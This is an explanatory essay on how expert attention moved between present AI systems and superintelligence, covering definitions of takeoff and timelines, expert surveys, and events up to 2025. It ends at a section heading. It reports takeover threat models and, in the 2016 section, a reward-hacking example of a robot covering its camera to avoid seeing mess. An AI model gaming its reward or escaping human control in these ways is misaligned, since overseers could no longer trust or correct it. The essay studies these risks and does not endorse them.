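# How expert debate about AI moves between present systems and superintelligence

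## What do near-term AI, superintelligence and takeoff mean?

Experts on artificial intelligence (AI) publicly discuss both the systems people already use and possible future machines far more capable than any person. The balance between these two subjects has shifted back and forth since the 1950s. Experts changing their minds is only one possible explanation for such a shift, though it is the one observers often give.

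Two expert statements made a decade apart show how much the emphasis can differ. In September 2016, Stone, Brooks and colleagues, a panel of seventeen scholars, delivered *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* to Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence. The report examined eight areas of city life, including transportation, healthcare and the workplace, and found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, gave three lectures in Toronto. According to Wells's *Driverless* (2026), he began by announcing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". "Takeover" here means that AI systems pursue goals and control what happens on Earth, and that a president who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as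 a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

The pair is weak evidence that the profession has reversed itself, because the Stanford panel's brief ended in 2030 and the lecturer gave only one person's view. Better evidence of a change of mind came from the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who hosted the lectures. He said that superintelligence is closer than he had ever believed, according to Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, which compares his current view with his own earlier one.

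### The basic terms

*Near-term AI* means the systems that exist now or that people expect within a few years, along with their uses and harms, such as software that screens job applicants, a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, or a self-driving taxi. In 2016, timing alone distinguished near-term AI from superintelligence, because hardly any AI researcher expected superintelligence soon. By late 2026 some forecasters expected it within a few years, so the distinction has to depend on the kind of machine under discussion. A warning about superintelligence arriving in 2027 therefore counts as a statement about superintelligence rather than near-term AI.

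*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Writers differ on which people and how much of the work. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind study *From AGI to ASI*, define it as matching the median human on most cognitive tasks. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) distinguishes a weak sense, in which a system performs roughly as well as an average human, from a full sense, in which it does nearly all human intellectual work on its own, at expert level or beyond. A machine could plausibly meet the weak standard years before the full one.

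Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that generality and level of ability are also separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence, so the word alone doesn't reliably show what someone is predicting.

*Superintelligence*, often shortened to ASI, is AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly every cognitive field. The usual starting point is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition of a mind that "greatly exceeds" human cognitive performance in almost every field of interest. *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a survey paper by Bostrom and Vincent Müller, repeats this definition.

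"Greatly" is vague, and later writers have defined it differently. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines a superintelligence as an AI that leads the best humans by twice as much as they lead the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. If the median professional scored 50 on some test and the best human scored 80, a superintelligence would need 140. Genewein and colleagues set a much higher standard. Their superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and would need perhaps a tenth of the time. Two people with identical expectations about future machines could therefore give quite different dates for "superintelligence".

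An *intelligence explosion* is a process in which AI improves AI and each improvement makes the next come sooner. For example, successive doublings of AI capabilities might take twelve months, then six, then three, and the explosion would last as long as that pattern did. Doubling every twelve months for a decade would be fast but steady growth, not an explosion. Most writers have in mind an explosion driven by *automated AI research*, in which AI systems design, train and test new AI systems.

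*Takeoff* is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A takeoff is fast if it takes days to about a year, and slow if it takes several years or decades. An intelligence explosion is one way it could happen. Genewein and colleagues describe others, such as building larger versions of existing systems, finding a new technical approach, or combining very many AI agents into a collective.

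Estimates of how long takeoff will last are comparable only if they are measured from the same starting point. The AI Futures Project starts from the "automated coder", an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a company trying to build AGI. Someone who starts from the point when AI matches the median human on most tasks may get a different duration for the same course of events. Takeoff is also different from what Christiano calls takeover, which concerns who is in control and could in principle follow a takeoff of any speed.

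### Arrival date and takeoff speed

A *timeline*, in this debate, is a forecast of when a given level of AI will arrive, though speakers often don't say which level they mean. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists endpoints that people have in mind, including the first system with a particular capability, the first effects in the physical world, the point when AI has taken over AI research, and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. Christiano's three-year figure measures the time to a takeover, so it is not a timeline for superintelligence, though the two are connected.

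A timeline gives a date and a takeoff has a duration. Neither fixes the other. Suppose that human-level AI arrives at the start of either 2028 or 2050, and that takeoff then lasts either six months or twenty-five years. (The figures are invented for the example.) Superintelligence then arrives on these dates:

| Human-level AI arrives | Fast takeoff: six months | Slow takeoff: twenty-five years |
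|---|---|---|
| January 2028 | July 2028 | January 2053 |
| January 2050 | July 2050 | January 2075 |

If human-level AI arrives late but takeoff is fast, superintelligence follows in July 2050. If human-level AI arrives twenty-two years earlier but takeoff is slow, superintelligence comes in January 2053, two and a half years later than in the first case. People would have a generation to get used to human-level machines before anything surpassed them in the slow case, but only six months in the fast one. So an expert can think that human-level AI is decades away and still regard superintelligence as a pressing subject, because there may be little time to react once human-level AI arrives.

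Forecasters estimate when AI will reach a milestone separately from how quickly superintelligence will follow, so a reader can accept one estimate and reject the other. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a median date of mid-2032 for the full automation of coding, with a 10th percentile of 2027 and a 90th percentile of 2085. Lifland also gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow within one year and a 60% chance within three.

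Timelines and takeoff speed are logically separate, but the same causes can change both. The group's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, had AI progress from full coding automation to superintelligence within 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They calculated that at that rate the takeoff would start later and take longer, lasting from late 2027 to mid-2029. Their forecasts have changed considerably since, but the calculation explains why people with early timelines often expect fast takeoffs too, and why listeners conflate the two.

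### Who counts as a public expert

A public expert is someone whose statements about AI carry weight with an audience because of what that person knows or does. The term covers academic researchers, researchers and executives at AI companies, forecasters, and scholars of AI policy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a similarly broad panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists, and forecasters who have strong records. These categories can overlap. Christiano, for example, is a former OpenAI researcher who had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation when he spoke in Toronto.

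Executives are a difficult case when counting expert statements. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that in November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for AI companies to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards before each step up. Both men know about systems the public has not seen, and both have a commercial interest in how people think about those systems. A count that includes executives will contain more about superintelligence than one limited to university departments, probably a lot more.

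Forecast dates also depend on which group is asked. In late 2025 the AI Futures Project compared several forecasts of AGI. Academics in a 2023 survey gave a median of 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. A combined forecast from two forecasting websites gave 2030. The boldest people building the technology, at Anthropic and OpenAI, gave dates such as 2027 and 2028. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the differences between groups because they answered different questions at different times, and a change of definition alone moved the academics' median by 69 years.

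There is also no neutral way to pick the best experts. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored several groups' forecasts against eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Eighteen months is a short test, and Todd chose which forecasts to compare. Still, anyone who had selected experts by their general forecasting record would have picked the group that did worst on AI.

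The mix of respondents affects a survey's overall results, even when the survey covers several groups. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports answers from 111 AI professionals. Safety researchers mostly wanted the world to build AGI "eventually, but not soon", whereas people in industry were more divided. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, so an overall average would mostly reflect their views. Fewer than a tenth were safety researchers, so the finding about them rests on about ten people. People also select themselves into each group. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field, since optimists are more likely to enter it.

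### What a shift can consist of

The claim that experts have shifted towards superintelligence can mean any of the following, alone or together:

- *Attention* has changed: experts talk about superintelligence more. The measure is the attention share, the fraction of a defined set of expert statements that deals with the subject.
- *Belief* has changed: experts think superintelligence nearer or likelier than they used to.
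- *The group that speaks* has changed: audiences now hear from different experts. Statisticians call the result a composition effect, a change in an average that comes from a change in who is counted, while no individual has changed.

Changing which experts are quoted can greatly change what experts appear to believe. Imagine that 10% of academics and 60% of company researchers expect superintelligence within five years. If journalists quote 80 academics and 20 company researchers, 20% of the people they quote expect it. If they later quote 40 academics and 60 company researchers, that share doubles to 40%, even though nobody has changed their mind.

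Experts can also pay attention to superintelligence without believing it is near. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, a member of the Stanford panel, asked fellows of a leading AI society when they expected superintelligence. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records eighty replies. Nobody chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose ten to twenty-five years, 67.5% chose more than twenty-five years and 25% said never. Etzioni published the results as evidence that experts did not see superintelligence as a threat. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell responded in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell had taken part in the poll and, according to AI Impacts, had answered more than twenty-five years.

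So Russell agreed with most respondents about the date but disagreed with Etzioni about whether the subject deserved alarm. According to FHI, the Oxford institute where Dafoe was a research associate, Dafoe and Russell also compared the poll with Müller and Bostrom's earlier survey, which Etzioni had set out to refute, and found the results similar. The two camps held similar beliefs about timing but gave the public opposite messages.

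This is possible because what people choose to discuss depends on more than when they expect superintelligence to arrive. Someone who gives it a one-in-ten chance this century may think the stakes are high enough to talk about little else. An expert may also say little about a view for years until a new book or a reporter's question prompts them to discuss it. In both cases, people talk more about superintelligence without changing their beliefs about it.

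Beliefs can also change without any change in what people talk about. The AI Futures Project works entirely on forecasting advanced AI, so its attention share can hardly rise, but its forecast dates have swung widely. During 2025, Lifland's median for full coding automation moved later, from 2030 to mid-2032. Then in November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace all of a company's human AI researchers, a more demanding milestone, would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. A change in belief is harder to see from outside when someone works on present systems. A hospital researcher who privately comes to expect superintelligence by 2030 may keep publishing about diagnostic software because that is their job, and a count of public statements would miss the change.

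News coverage tends to merge these ideas. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), published on 19 November, ran under a headline in which "experts" say that superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as the following year. The quotation in the title suggests that somebody has changed their mind, and the headline draws more attention to superintelligence. To tell whether experts as a group have changed their views, a reader would need to know what other experts think now and what they were saying a year earlier.

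## How did expert attention move between 1950 and 2021?

### Turing, Good and the first warnings

Alan Turing was talking publicly about machines overtaking people five years before artificial intelligence had a name. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a lecture that BBC radio broadcast on 15 May 1951, he argued that it was reasonable to call digital computers brains. He went further in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (c.1951), a talk for a BBC discussion programme, where he said that once machines could think, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, 2012). He added that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage.

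It is hard to tell how worried Turing was. According to *Mocking AI Panic*, he joked that people might keep machines in their place by "turning off the power at strategic moments", and said that the pig or the rat might just as easily supersede us. Burden et al. (2023) point out that in his 1950 paper on machine intelligence he had admitted he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his views.

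I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, defined an ultraintelligent machine in his 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good expected that such a machine could design better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Muehlhauser traces the idea back to Good's writing in 1959. Good also presented it to professional audiences before publishing the paper. His own note, reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, mentions talks at a Los Angeles conference in October 1962 and at an engineers' meeting in January 1963. Good supported building such a machine, and organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* quotes him as saying that human survival "depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent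 machine".

Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, was gloomier. In a 1960 essay quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, he warned that the "dominance of the machine" was getting closer as machines became more efficient.

These were a few eminent people, and how many of their colleagues agreed is unknown. The earliest poll that *Future progress in artificial intelligence* lists dates from 1972. Optimism about machines matching people is easier to document, but a researcher could share it without considering what would come afterward. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said in 1957 that "in a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Open Philanthropy (2016), a foundation that became a major funder of AI safety work, cites the remark as a sign of widespread over-optimism, though Simon gave no date.

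### Disappointment and narrower aims

In June 1972 ten men, nearly all of them from AI research or computing companies, met on Lake Como in Italy to discuss the social implications of machine intelligence. Donald Michie, who ran the AI department at Edinburgh, organised the meeting and put Good's paper on the reading list. *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) reconstructs the discussion from archives. The participants feared both distant dangers and ones that ordinary software could create. They worried about losing control of systems too complex to understand, about AI helping "political megalomaniacs", and about countries competing ruthlessly to build it.

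They did very little about any of them. John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought it "too early to speculate". The group signed a conclusion that machine intelligence needed more time to develop, and made no commitments. Michie tried to arrange another meeting in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but could not find the money or the participants.

Michie also polled sixty-seven British and American computer scientists. Of those who answered a question on the risk of an eventual machine "takeover", about half called it negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. Michie published almost nothing about how he chose the sixty-seven, so the proportions may not hold for the field. But if they are roughly right, many researchers in 1972 took the risk seriously while saying little about it in public.

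Powell thinks money was part of the reason. Michie first planned the meeting around threats, then widened it to include benefits while a government-backed review was putting his funding at risk. The reviewer was James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field, who spent two months reading and talking to researchers for Britain's Science Research Council. In the *Lighthill Report* (1973), he wrote that most of them confessed to "a pronounced feeling of disappointment".

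Lighthill singled out the *combinatorial explosion* as the general cause. When a program solves problems by trying combinations of facts, the number of combinations grows far faster than the number of facts. Five items can be ordered in 120 ways, and ten in more than 3.6 million. Faster computers helped little with this growth. He concluded that programs succeeded only when their designers built in a great deal of human knowledge about one particular problem. His best example was DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of chemicals from laboratory measurements.

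Lighthill mentions letters from "able and respected scientists" who in 1972 still thought that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He does not name the writers, though the people he thanks for their help include Good, McCarthy, Michie and Marvin Minsky of MIT. He advises comparing such forecasts with the record of earlier ones.

British academics and funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. When funding returned after 1982, much of it went to "knowledge-based systems", better known as *expert systems*. An expert system stores a specialist's rules and applies them to one narrow job, such as diagnosing an infection or checking that the parts of a computer order fit together. This was very close to the kind of work Lighthill had said could succeed. Companies bought many of these systems in the 1980s, then found that the rules cost a lot to maintain and failed on cases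 nobody had foreseen. By the end of the decade the market had collapsed, and AI went through a second slump.

This lasting retreat involved the whole profession. Müller and Bostrom write that general AI became "merely a long-term guiding idea" for most researchers, who worked on specific scientific and engineering problems. It is much less clear what those researchers privately expected of the far future.

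### Vinge and the mailing lists

Superintelligence came back into discussion from outside mainstream AI. In March 1993, Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, told a symposium co-sponsored by NASA that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993) quoted Good, who had thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not before 2000. Vinge knew that enthusiasts had been making such predictions for decades, so he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

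He could cite expert support from a workshop that the computer company Thinking Machines held in August 1992. Most participants thought that computers would match the brain's raw processing power in ten to forty years. But the workshop was called "How We Will Build a Machine that Thinks", so it was unlikely to attract doubters, and hardware as powerful as a brain would still be some way short of a superintelligence.

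Much of the discussion over the following years took place online. The Extropians, who hoped to overcome human limits through technology, ran a mailing list whose members included Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson, Ray Kurzweil and Minsky, according to *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*. In September 1998, members debated Vinge's claim that nobody could see past the arrival of superhuman minds. One contributor to *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* replied that even if people were like ants beside such minds, they might still predict some of what those minds would do.

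Much of this early interest was hopeful. A second mailing list opened in March 1999 for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity "as fast as possible", according to its notice, *LIST*. Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute was founded in 2000. By the time of Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues' *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, its stated aim had become to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. The investor Peter Thiel began funding the institute in 2005. A year later he, Yudkowsky and Kurzweil started the Singularity Summit at Stanford, according to a book excerpt in Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer*.

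This circle now looks more important than it did at the time, partly because people remember the members who later became famous. Of the names above, only Minsky was a leading figure in academic AI. A vote at a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary gives some idea of opinion closer to the mainstream. Asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% of 123 voters said in more than fifty years, and another 41% said never.

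### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* was a bestseller, and AI researchers eventually felt they had to respond. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on long-term AI futures. AAAI's published terms of reference for the panel included the prospect of computers surpassing human intelligence. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists twenty-five participants, including Andrew Ng, Oren Etzioni and Peter Stone, who later chaired the Stanford panel of 2016.

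The members conferred by email and phone for several months, then met in California in February 2009. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, about a "coming singularity" and about large-scale loss of control. One subgroup suggested that scientists should tell the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were, and direct attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". The panel had plenty of these in mind:

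- protecting people's privacy;
- making automated reasoning easier to understand;
- stopping criminals from building malware that learns;
- deciding who is liable when an autonomous system causes harm.

The two chairs gave little argument for the skepticism. They observed that AI had advanced gracefully and that AI scientists found the pace somewhat disappointing. Both points bear more on timelines than on the speed of takeoff. Some panelists wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and study how likely it was. The chairs reported no vote, so the size of this minority is unknown. The panel is still the best evidence of what prominent AI researchers thought at the time, though Horvitz's association chose the panelists and two people summarised their views.

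Panelists presented the findings at a conference in Pasadena on 15 July 2009, according to its programme (IJCAI, 2009). Ten days later, the blog post *Imagining the Singularity in 1965…* (2009) discussed the New York Times report, headlined "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man".

### Bostrom's book and the open letter

Bart Selman, the panel's other chair, recalled in his slides *Intelligence Explosion* that in 2009 the warnings had come from outside AI and had struck the panel as alarmist. Within about five years, "a good fraction" of AI researchers felt differently. He attributed the change mainly to machines beginning to see and hear. Researchers had spent decades on planning and reasoning methods that assumed somebody else would supply the perception, and now they could connect the two. Neural networks from the 1980s had started to work once they had vastly more data and computing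 power, which many researchers had not expected. Selman gave no count, so "a good fraction" is one well-placed observer's impression. But by his account, researchers were changing their minds because of technical results as well as anything they read.

In 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek joined the AI researcher Stuart Russell in an article warning that creating AI might be the last big event in human history. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published that summer, argued that takeoff might be fast, and that the makers of a superintelligence could then find it impossible to control. Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter, adding that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The book became a bestseller and brought a wider audience to an argument that Bostrom and a few others had been having on mailing lists.

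In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark co-founded, held a conference in Puerto Rico and published an open letter on research priorities for "robust and beneficial" AI. More than 8,000 people eventually signed it, including Horvitz, Selman and other members of the 2009 panel. Musk gave the institute $10 million for research grants.

The letter made it respectable for AI researchers to discuss the subject, but the signatures are poor evidence of what the signers believed. The text asked for research to make sure that AI systems do what people want and did not mention superintelligence, so someone who cared only about self-driving cars could support it. The attached list of research topics covered unemployment, legal liability and autonomous weapons as well as long-term control. It quoted the 2009 panel on intelligence explosions, including both the panel's skepticism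 and its call for more research.

Critics answered quickly. Ng, by then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, said in March 2015 that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. He thought job losses from automation were a more urgent problem. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had already written that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI being developed in the next few hundred years.

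Russell replied to Ng's Mars comparison that humanity was in effect already planning to move to Mars without asking what people would breathe there. He and Ng disagreed about whether anyone can do useful safety work before knowing what the dangerous machine will look like. Etzioni's 2016 poll could not settle that question because he asked respondents only when superintelligence would arrive.

### Back to systems in use

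Some of the people most worried about advanced AI now began to write about ordinary machine learning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and four other researchers, came out in June 2016. They thought that talk of extreme scenarios often became needlessly speculative, and proposed to study accidents that researchers could reproduce in existing systems. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, list the paper's five problems:

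- *Negative side effects:* a system damages something its instructions didn't mention.
- *Reward hacking:* a system earns a high score without doing the job.
- *Scalable oversight:* people cannot afford to check everything a system does.
- *Safe exploration:* a system has to try new actions without causing a disaster.
- *Distributional shift:* a system meets conditions unlike those in its training.

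"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrates reward hacking with a cleaning robot. If the robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it can succeed by covering its camera. People can want that fixed without believing in superintelligence. But Roytburg and Miller connect several of the paper's problems to older fears. They link scalable oversight, for example, to Bostrom's question of how people could supervise a superintelligence. The examples had changed, but the worry behind some of them was probably the same as before.

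Other researchers turned to current systems because those systems were already hurting people. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined software that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, the software had wrongly rated 45% of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. The manufacturer replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Mathematicians then showed that both sides could be right, because no imperfect score can meet both standards when two groups reoffend at different rates. Somebody therefore has to choose which kind of fairness matters more.

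In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that identify a person's sex from a photograph. The worst program misidentified the sex of 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while no program did so for more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Findings like this gave the field a research problem to work on as well as a cause to campaign for.

Gebru also wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with the linguist Emily Bender and two others. It appeared in March 2021, when language models were growing rapidly. The authors argued that ever larger models used a great deal of energy and absorbed prejudices from text that nobody could properly inspect. They called such a model a "stochastic parrot" because, in their view, it strings words together by probability, with no reference to meaning, while readers imagine a mind behind the fluent result. They were criticising both present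 harms and the habit of treating language models as a step towards real understanding. Google, where Gebru helped lead the ethics team, had objected to the paper before it was published, and she left in December 2020. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said she had resigned. The dispute made the paper far better known than most conference papers, so its fame is a bad guide to how many researchers agreed with it.

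### Two communities

By then, people who studied the dangers of AI belonged to two fairly separate groups, *AI safety* and *AI ethics*. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) dates the formal beginnings of both to the mid-2010s, when organisations were adopting AI systems.

Safety researchers and ethics researchers often described the same failure differently. Suppose that a program for screening job applicants keeps rejecting women. A safety researcher would tend to say that the developers gave the program the wrong objective, and look for a better one. An ethics researcher would more likely ask what shaped the company's past hiring decisions, who chose to automate them, and how a rejected applicant could appeal. Safety researchers usually used the word "alignment" to mean getting a system to pursue the intended goal, and ethics researchers asked whose goal that was.

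Ethics and safety researchers also met in different places. Two conferences on ethics and fairness, now called AIES and FAccT, began in February 2018. Technical safety researchers published mostly at general machine learning conferences, if they used conferences at all. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes a community that recruited and argued through web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by building a separate intellectual community, these researchers avoided some of academia's problems but may have lost some of its strengths.

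Much of the money for safety came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and gives great weight to the risk of human extinction. *A genealogy of AI safety* calls safety a "one-donor field" until government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector* says these donors favoured technical questions over social ones. Ethics researchers relied more on universities, technology companies and foundations concerned with social justice. When Gebru opened an independent research institute in December 2021, its backers included the Ford and MacArthur foundations.

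Roytburg and Miller measured the separation by looking at who co-wrote papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp, though much of their data comes from after 2021. They sorted authors crudely, by checking their papers for keywords from two lists. Half of the authors with two or more papers had used keywords from both lists, so the division was less clear than one would conclude from the 83.1% figure alone.

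Both communities were also a small part of AI research. Roytburg and Miller judged that 6,442 of 102,329 papers, about 6%, dealt with safety or ethics. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that the specialist ethics conferences accounted for 2.5% of the papers at ten leading venues over the same years.

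## How did the emphasis swing between 2022 and 2026?

### 2023: from ChatGPT to Bletchley Park

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could try for free. AI safety and AI ethics had been small specialities until then, but they now had a mass audience, and within about four months researchers from the two fields were arguing with each other in public.

In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio. The letter raised both near and distant dangers, asking whether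 people should let machines spread propaganda and take over jobs, and whether they should build minds that might replace them.

The letter cited the "stochastic parrots" paper in its first footnote, and Gebru, Bender and their two co-authors responded with a statement. They accused the letter's backers of spreading fear about imaginary minds while companies exploited workers, took people's writing and pictures without consent, and gathered power. They wanted rules on transparency and accountability. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in Time that a six-month pause was far too short and that governments should shut down large training runs indefinitely. None of the leading companies agreed to the pause. Musk had registered a new AI company earlier that month, which gave critics a reason to doubt his motives.

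Hinton left Google at the beginning of May to speak freely about the dangers of AI. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of the three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Signing did not commit them to any date or policy, but it is better evidence of alarm than the 2015 letter, because someone who thought extinction too remote to discuss would have had no reason to sign.

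Politicians began discussing the subject within weeks. O'Shaughnessy (2023) noted in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* that Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, had spoken of "superintelligent" AI after meeting company heads, and that President Biden had described an Oval Office discussion of whether AI could overtake human thinking. Superintelligence had also come up in congressional hearings and at the UN Security Council.

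O'Shaughnessy, a visiting fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thought this attention was misplaced. He argued that the urgency came from assuming that more data and computing power would keep producing better systems, although both were getting harder to buy and the systems still made up basic facts. Some of his doubts now look weaker. For example, he credited AI's celebrated scientific discoveries to the people who had set up the problems, but AI systems have since made mathematical breakthroughs with much less human help.

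His account of what the companies gained holds up better, because it described things that had already happened. The White House had just negotiated voluntary commitments that covered only models more powerful than any in existence, which largely exempted the products already on sale. In the Senate, Altman had proposed licences for future models and avoided hard questions about privacy and copyright.

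Others accused the companies of acting in their own interest. In late October Andrew Ng told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were creating fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI, models that anyone can download and alter. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei by name of lobbying for rules that would leave a few companies in control. Meta was giving its own models away, so it also had a stake in the argument.

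Sunak's government held the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most advanced models might cause serious and even catastrophic harm. Over a hundred trade unions, campaign groups and individual experts had complained beforehand that the organisers were shutting out the people AI already affected. Kamala Harris, the American vice-president, raised a similar concern in London on the opening day, asking whether it is not existential for an old man to lose his health cover because of a faulty algorithm.

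### 2024 to February 2025: products, rules and rivals

Over the following year, governments turned towards the uses of AI and the competition to supply it. The hosts of the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, gave innovation and inclusivity as much prominence as safety. The European Union's AI Act, which came into force that August, regulates AI mostly by use. It sets heavy requirements for systems that screen job applicants or assess borrowers, but it also has a chapter on the most powerful general models.

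OpenAI's priorities also seemed to be changing. In July 2023 it set up a team to work out how people could control a superintelligence, and promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

A California bill, SB 1047, openly divided the experts. It would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to guard against catastrophes, such as a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage. Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported it. Ng, LeCun and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li opposed it, and Li argued that it would hurt universities and open-source developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models based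 on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. It would have covered a large model that answers customers' questions but not a small one that makes medical decisions, even though the small one might do more harm.

Company leaders and former employees, meanwhile, kept writing about superintelligence, often hopefully. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024 and urged the United States to reach superintelligence before China. In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was beginning to aim beyond AGI, at superintelligence. Parekh's newsletter essay *AI* (2026), which brings together fourteen voices on the subject, dates the run of essays by American laboratory leaders to 2024. So the return to present uses shows up much more clearly in laws and summits than in what AI's builders wrote.

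Competition came to dominate the debate in early 2025. On 20 January Donald Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety. The same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open model that came close to OpenAI's best at reasoning. A week later, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day.

The French government called its summit of 10 and 11 February 2025 the AI *Action* Summit. President Emmanuel Macron used it to announce €109 billion of investment. J. D. Vance, the US vice president, told delegates that he had come to talk about opportunity and that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". About sixty countries signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain did not, and that week Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

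This time the dissenters were the people worried about advanced AI. Amodei called the Paris summit a missed opportunity and said that AI systems might amount to a new country of geniuses by 2026 or 2027. Bengio had just led about a hundred experts in writing a long report for the attending governments on AI's risks, but the delegates gave it little prominence. The governments had turned to other topics, though neither side had much new evidence about when superintelligence would arrive.

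### April to October 2025: superintelligence as a company goal

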